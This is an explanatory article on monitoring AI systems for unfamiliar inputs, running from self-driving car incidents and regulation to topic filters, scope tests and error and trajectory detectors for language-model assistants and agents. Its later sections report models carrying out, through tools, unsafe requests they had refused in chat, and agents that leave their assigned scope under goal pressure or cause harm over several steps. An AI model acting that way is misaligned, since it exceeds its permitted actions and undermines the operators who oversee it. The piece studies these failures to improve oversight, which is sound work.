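Low battery charge is an easy boundary to monitor, and the date of the fireworks was known in advance. Waymo could have set a higher minimum charge for that evening or kept more cars away from the area. The lit firework is a better case for novelty detection, if the alarm came early enough for the car to stop or steer around it.

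In November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled in traffic when heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) quotes a local news site as reporting water up to three feet deep in places. Water depth is easy to include in an ODD but hard to measure with a camera. Operators could use flood warnings and maps of low-lying streets to keep cars away from deep water, so the cars don't have to measure it. Once a car reaches deep water, stopping may well be safer than driving on, even if it blocks the road.

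### How a logged novelty becomes a known boundary

Waymo's response to the power cut shows how an operator can turn an unexpected event into a condition that its cars check for. To do this regularly, the operator needs to record the input, the novelty score, the model's answer, the software version, the fallback and what happened afterwards for each alarm. Such records aren't always available. Skores reports that, according to the NTSB, no US federal rule requires partial driving automation systems to record data during crashes.

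Suppose several of the trucks raise novelty alarms on the same stretch of motorway one afternoon. Reviewers look at the images and find wildfire smoke, which the ODD doesn't mention. They test the model on smoky images and find that it reliably detects stopped vehicles when visibility is at least 200 metres. If the trucks have a sensor that measures visibility, the developers can then set a minimum visibility somewhat above that, such as 250 metres. If not, they can add a sensor or have dispatchers cancel trips when the authorities report smoke.

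The developers may also collect smoky images and retrain the model to work in thicker smoke. They must then repeat the old tests as well as run new ones, because retraining can make the model worse in conditions it used to handle. A model-side detector needs new reference data and a new threshold, since the model's activations will have changed.

The visibility limit has to be working before the developers add smoky images to the detector's familiar data. After that, the detector will probably stop raising alarms for smoke, including smoke too thick for the model.

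Review doesn't always lead to a new limit. If the model handles the new condition well, the developers can add it to the application scope, as with the black ceilings described earlier. If the cause was a dirty lens, the remedy is better lens cleaning rather than more training data.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that AESOP could learn from the language model's verdicts, so that a harmless object doesn't set off the slow reasoning twice. This would save time but be risky without human review. In their air-taxi test, GPT-4 failed to call for a fallback in 11% of the dangerous cases. If the system stored those cases as harmless, the novelty detector might never flag them again.

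A log of alarms doesn't include the inputs the detector missed, so the operator should also review a random sample of accepted inputs, along with every accident and near miss, whether or not a monitor raised an alarm.

### Current rules and guidance

In aviation, EASA's non-binding *Concept Paper* recommends that developers design a system that can check whether its inputs are within the ODD, in both the range of each parameter and the distribution, and that informs the user. A boundary monitor can check the range, but checking the distribution requires something closer to novelty detection.

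For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 157 sets the handover and stopping rules described above. Loba and colleagues note that manufacturers also need a safety argument to get type approval for automated vehicles, and cite the EU's 2022 regulation on the subject. In the United States, the NTSB can recommend changes after a crash but can't order them.

The EU AI Act sets broader duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider, usually the developer, must supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Human overseers must be able to notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and to interrupt the system safely.

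Under the Act, the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions and monitor how the system works. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A deployer may struggle to notice unexpected performance without some form of runtime monitoring, although the Act doesn't prescribe a novelty detector.

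These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed them. The new date is December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Cars and aircraft are mostly exempt from the Act's direct duties because the EU regulates them through separate laws.

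US guidance on medical devices is most relevant to the retraining step. The Food and Drug Administration's 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans lets a manufacturer first seeking approval for an AI model describe future changes, the manufacturer's tests for them and the risks they carry. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A manufacturer could use such a plan to retrain a model on images from a new type of scanner. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.

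## How do language models change the problem?

Most of the monitors described so far compare an input with a sample of the training data. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a large language model usually doesn't have such a sample. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that the training text is often proprietary, and that processing all of it would be too expensive even with access. A small sample could easily be biased because the text is so varied.

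Even with the full text, "unlike the training data" would be a poor test for the bank, because a question about lasagne probably resembles thousands of pages in the training text, and the bank doesn't want its assistant to answer it. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) consider it practically impossible to write anything like an ODD for a general-purpose model, and recommend setting requirements and running tests for each application instead, in the Fraunhofer IAIS white paper *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*. The scope then comes from the operator, and two operators can want opposite responses to the same question from the same model. Operators usually write the scope in a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's message.

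Correct answers can also be out of scope. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that should only explain how to configure a clinical research platform. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, a medically correct answer may still breach regulations. A monitor that catches only wrong answers, as Guérin and colleagues wanted for image classifiers, would miss that answer.

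### Boundaries a bank can still check

Many limits are still easy to write down. Here is how an imaginary bank might check five of them:

| Boundary | What the bank checks | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Supported languages | Which language the message is in | Small classifier |
| Input length | Number of tokens (words or pieces of words) | Rule |
| Knowledge cut-off, the date when the training text ends | Whether the answer needs current facts, such as interest rates | Classifier, then a rule to fetch them from the bank's database |
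| Permitted topics | Whether the request is part of the assistant's job | Classifier |
| Permitted tools | Whether the requested action is on a list and within its limits | Rule |

A rule that looks for dates can miss questions that need information from after the model's training cut-off. It can find the date in "What did the central bank do last March?", but "What's your mortgage rate?" also needs current information and contains no date. It is safer for the bank to list the subjects that change and always look up the current information on them.

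Suppose a customer writes, "Move £200 to my savings. And should I put the rest in your share fund?" The message passes the length and language checks. The topic classifier recognises a transfer, which is permitted, and a question about a fund. The assistant may state the fund's published terms but not give investment advice. The model can only submit a request for the transfer. Ordinary code then checks that the customer has logged in, owns both accounts and is within the daily limit. For the fund question, the system fetches the current terms, and a second classifier checks the draft answer for anything that amounts to a recommendation.

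The bank should enforce the limits on tools through rules in the payment software rather than rely on the model, because those rules work the same way whatever the model writes. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested models on 2,304 prompts and found that they often refused an unsafe request in conversation but carried it out when they had a tool for it. In some cases, they carried out 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

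### From intent classifiers to topic filters

Before large language models, a typical assistant sorted each message into one of a fixed list of intents, such as "check balance" or "transfer money", and ran the matching program. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test for such systems, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 queries covering 150 intents and 1,200 queries that fit none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". The out-of-scope queries were hard to collect, because only about 69% of those that people wrote for the purpose were really out of scope.

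The researchers compared three methods: adding a 151st class for everything else, rejecting queries when the classifier's top probability was low, and running a separate in-or-out classifier first. BERT, the best classifier, identified about 96% of in-scope queries correctly, but it caught only 40% of out-of-scope ones with the extra class and 52% with the probability threshold. The most any system caught was 66%, and that system needed 250 out-of-scope training examples and had a lower in-scope accuracy of 91%. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) still uses the dataset, testing a detector on it and on Banking77, which has 13,083 queries sorted into 77 banking intents.

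An assistant built on a language model has no list of intents, so a topic filter compares each message with a description of the assistant's job. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, trained such filters for Singapore's Government Technology Agency. There are no real conversations to train on before an assistant launches, so they had GPT-4o generate system prompts, with on-topic and off-topic messages for each. The filter takes a system prompt and a message and estimates the probability that the message is off-topic, so it can work for a new assistant without retraining.

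They tested the filters on about 17,000 invented pairs, about half of them off-topic:

| Method | Precision (flagged messages that were off-topic) | Recall (off-topic messages flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained filter that reads both texts together | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained filter that reads them separately, then compares | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Similarity of untrained embeddings | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o told to refuse off-topic messages | 0.94 | 0.97 |

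The similarity method had an AUROC of 0.89, so a different threshold would have caught more off-topic messages but also raised more false alarms. The trained filters also had an advantage, because the test pairs came from the same generator as their training data. On an outside collection of harmful and harmless prompts, the first filter's recall fell to 0.68 and the second's to 0.82.

If only 1 in 100 of the bank's messages were off-topic, then out of every 10,000 messages the best filter would flag about 99 off-topic ones and about 99 legitimate ones. At that rate, politely asking the user to rephrase would be a reasonable fallback, but ending the conversation would not.

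The filters take about 0.03 seconds per message on a modest graphics processor. Chua and colleagues worked mostly in English. They also cut the filters' inputs to about 1,000 tokens, so a bank using one should limit inputs to that length or less. They note that "off-topic" means little if the system prompt allows almost anything.

### Models told to stay on topic

The simplest option is to describe the scope in the system prompt and tell the model to refuse everything else. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for 21 single-purpose assistants, including one for a bank. Each system prompt listed what the assistant should and shouldn't do and gave sample refusals. Each assistant received 50 legitimate questions per language and 3,351 off-topic ones, in English, Chinese and Hindi. The off-topic questions came from a collection of multiple-choice exam questions,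 and the researchers also tested versions reworded to look relevant to the assistant's job.

The table gives English results for some of the 26 models. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates, so a model scores well only if both are high.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised ones refused | Overall |
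|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

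The overall score can hide a high rate of wrongly refused questions. GPT-4o mini scored about the same as Qwen-3 but refused more than a third of legitimate questions, which would be unacceptable for a bank whose customers mostly ask about banking. Results also varied by language. Llama 3.3 refused 70% of plain off-topic questions in English but only 55% in Chinese and Hindi, so an operator needs to test each supported language separately.

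Some models refused off-topic questions less reliably once they had answered one. As a human resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions before answering one and 53% afterward. Phi-4's refusal rate fell from 88% to 59%, while Gemma-3's hardly changed. A separate filter that reads each message on its own avoids this problem, but it can't interpret a follow-up such as "and the other one?"

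Reminding models of their system prompt after each question helped some of them a great deal. It raised Llama 3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. But one of the two reminders tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reduced its acceptance of legitimate questions from 97% to 57%, so developers have to test any such change on both kinds of question.

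#### Forbidden requests close to the business

Exam questions are far novelty for a bank's assistant, whose customers are more likely to ask for something close to its job. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested requests of this kind for invented organisations in eight industries. The financial company's assistant, for example, was allowed to describe the company's products but not to give investment advice. Models answered more than 95% of straightforward permitted requests correctly, but their average refusal rates for plainly forbidden ones ranged from only 13% to 40%. GPT-5 refused 13%, compared with 98% of plain exam questions in OffTopicEval. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 27%, compared with 99.9% in OffTopicEval.

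The contrast is probably exaggerated. COMPASS counts a response to a forbidden request as correct only if the model declines to give a substantive answer. An assistant that stated a fund's published terms but declined to recommend it could fail the test, though a bank might accept that response. The two studies also used different system prompts.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, allow for partial answers by listing what the response to each test request must include and what it must avoid. Each of their 900 requests to 30 invented companies involves at least two policies, as the question about the share fund does. They also tested five models on the same policies one at a time. Error rates were 2.4% to 4.2% with one policy and 15.9% to 49.3% with several. GPT-5.5 made the fewest errors.

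In 1,000 real cases from deployed chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one policy, and those were about three times as likely to go wrong. The researchers also wrote 30 requests for each of three American city governments' chatbots, and an automatic judge marked 44 of the 90 answers wrong. They designed these requests to expose failures. When a language model wrote requests from the policies without that guidance, the error rate on two test models was 4%, compared with 32% for the full method. The high rates therefore don't measure how often a typical customer gets a bad answer. The judge also missed about 30% of the errors that people found, so the models probably failed more of the tests than reported.

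The most common failure was giving restricted information before checking a required condition. A bank can prevent some of these failures by making the software that reads account balances require a login. The model then can't reveal a balance before the customer logs in, because it doesn't have the balance yet.

### Novelty detection on text embeddings

An operator who can't get the training text can collect examples of acceptable messages and treat those as the familiar data. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 40,000 harmless prompts. The detector embeds each message with three models and, for each embedding, computes four measures of how the message sits among its neighbours, such as how many harmless prompts are unusually close to it. It fits a distribution to the resulting 12 numbers for harmless prompts and flags messages whose numbers fit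 that distribution badly.

When set to catch 95% of offensive messages, the detector wrongly flagged 2.0% and 3.5% of harmless prompts in two tests, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for the best competing method. However, the harmless prompts were instructions to an assistant, while the offensive messages came from separate collections of online abuse, so the detector may have succeeded partly by recognising a different style of writing.

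The study tested harmful messages, not off-topic ones. A detector fitted to general harmless prompts would probably accept the lasagne question, because people often ask assistants for recipes. The bank would have to fit the detector to its own customers' messages. Near novelty would still be a problem, since "What does your share fund charge?" and "Should I buy your share fund?" use similar words.

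The older methods fit better when a model has one narrow task and its developers have the training data. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarise news articles that receives a recipe. The paper's detector uses the embeddings of individual tokens instead of one embedding for the whole text, and it improved detection for summarisation and translation.

### Can these signals predict wrong answers?

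A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The simplest warning sign is therefore low probability, which perplexity summarises over an answer of T tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p_t ),

where p_t is the probability the model gave to the t-th token. If every token in a 50-token answer had a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would be 1.11. If one of them, perhaps the interest rate, had a probability of only 0.1, it would rise to just 1.16. Averaging can hide the one doubtful figure that matters to the customer.

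At Qualcomm, Liu and colleagues adapted two novelty detectors for image classifiers by treating each token as a choice among the model's whole vocabulary. One of them estimates how far the model's activations are from the point where a different token would come out on top:

distance = (l_top − l_other) / ‖w_top − w_other‖,

where l is a token's logit and w is the list of weights that produces it. With logits of 9 and 7 and weight lists 4 apart, the distance is 0.5. A short distance is suspect. The detector averages this over likely alternatives and over the whole answer. The original method also needs the average activations on the training data, which the researchers replace with a point calculated from the model's own weights.

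On three sets of reasoning questions and two fairly small models, the detector's AUROC for wrong answers was 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for perplexity. Even at 0.78, when one wrong answer is paired with one right answer, the detector scores the wrong one as safer more than a fifth of the time. Its advantage over perplexity can shrink when answers are only a few words long, as many of a bank's answers would be.

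Other detectors use a small classifier, called a probe, trained to recognise wrong answers from the model's activations. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) includes a version that makes its prediction before the model has written anything, so a system could send the question to a person straight away. But activations may add little to what the output already reveals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), Li, Ma and Wang built a strong detector from the question, the answer's text, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding activations raised its AUROC by about 0.004 on one task and 0.039 on another.

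In the first task, models had to name entries in catalogues of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer was wrong if it named an entry that didn't exist. The detector was already nearly perfect, so it had little room to improve. But an operator with the catalogue wouldn't need a detector, because a program could look up each entry. The bank can check product names, fees and branch addresses the same way.

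None of these signals shows whether a question is in scope. The model may answer a question about lasagne confidently and correctly. The bank therefore needs a topic check even if it has a good error detector.

### Agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results. Each step can look normal even when the run as a whole enters a situation the developers never tested. *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents with 9,308 runs, found that in many harmful runs the harm built up over several steps instead of coming from one dangerous command. Often the agent had failed to infer from the project's files what it should leave alone.

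Averaging embeddings is a problem here too, because one strange step in a 20-step plan contributes only a twentieth of the average. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports that standard novelty detectors on embeddings reached an F1 score of at most 0.69 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). A detector that reads the steps in order and compares them with the task reached 0.88 to 0.94 on test sets with equal numbers of good and bad plans. It takes 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run before each action.

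*TrajAD* (2026) proposes checking an agent's run periodically, stopping before the next step if something is wrong, and retrying from just before the error. Models were worse at identifying the faulty step than at noticing that a run had gone wrong. Going back only works for steps the agent can undo, and it may not be able to undo a payment.

These detectors look for faulty plans, so they provide only indirect evidence about unfamiliar situations. For now, an operator can rely more on limits that apply to the whole run. If the bank's agent may transfer up to £500 at a time, ten transfers of £400 would each pass that check, but a daily limit of £1,000 would stop the third.

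Telling an agent its limits isn't enough to keep it within them. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect the boundaries of an assignment when they are under pressure to reach a goal, and eight models did so in 34% to 87% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 was more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and much better at staying in scope, but across all eight models, the more capable ones didn't reliably stay in scope more often.

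### Do broader models need less monitoring?

The case for less monitoring is strongest for unusual wording. An intent classifier trained on 100 examples of each request may fail on slang, spelling mistakes or a long story about a lost card. A large language model usually answers correctly despite such variation, which image research calls covariate shift, so an alarm for every unusual message would mostly interrupt good answers. The best models in OffTopicEval also refused nearly all the exam questions without a separate filter.

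A broad model can still receive inputs it handles badly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes such models as "fundamentally bounded by their training data" and warns of confident mistakes on rare cases and in new domains. These mistakes are harder to notice than an intent classifier's. When a classifier misreads an out-of-scope question, the customer gets an unrelated reply and can usually tell that something went wrong. A language model produces a relevant, well-written answer whether or not it is right, and Li and colleagues call fluency an unreliable guide to factual accuracy.

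A language model's breadth also lets an assistant do more things that its operator never approved. A balance-checking program can't give investment advice, but a language model can, and it may do so well enough that neither the customer nor the bank sees a problem. A bank that switches to a language model can worry less about how customers phrase their questions, but it needs stricter checks on topics, tools and current facts. If the assistant quotes last year's savings rate from memory, the answer will read as well as one with today's rate, and the bank can catch the mistake only by comparing the answer with its own records.
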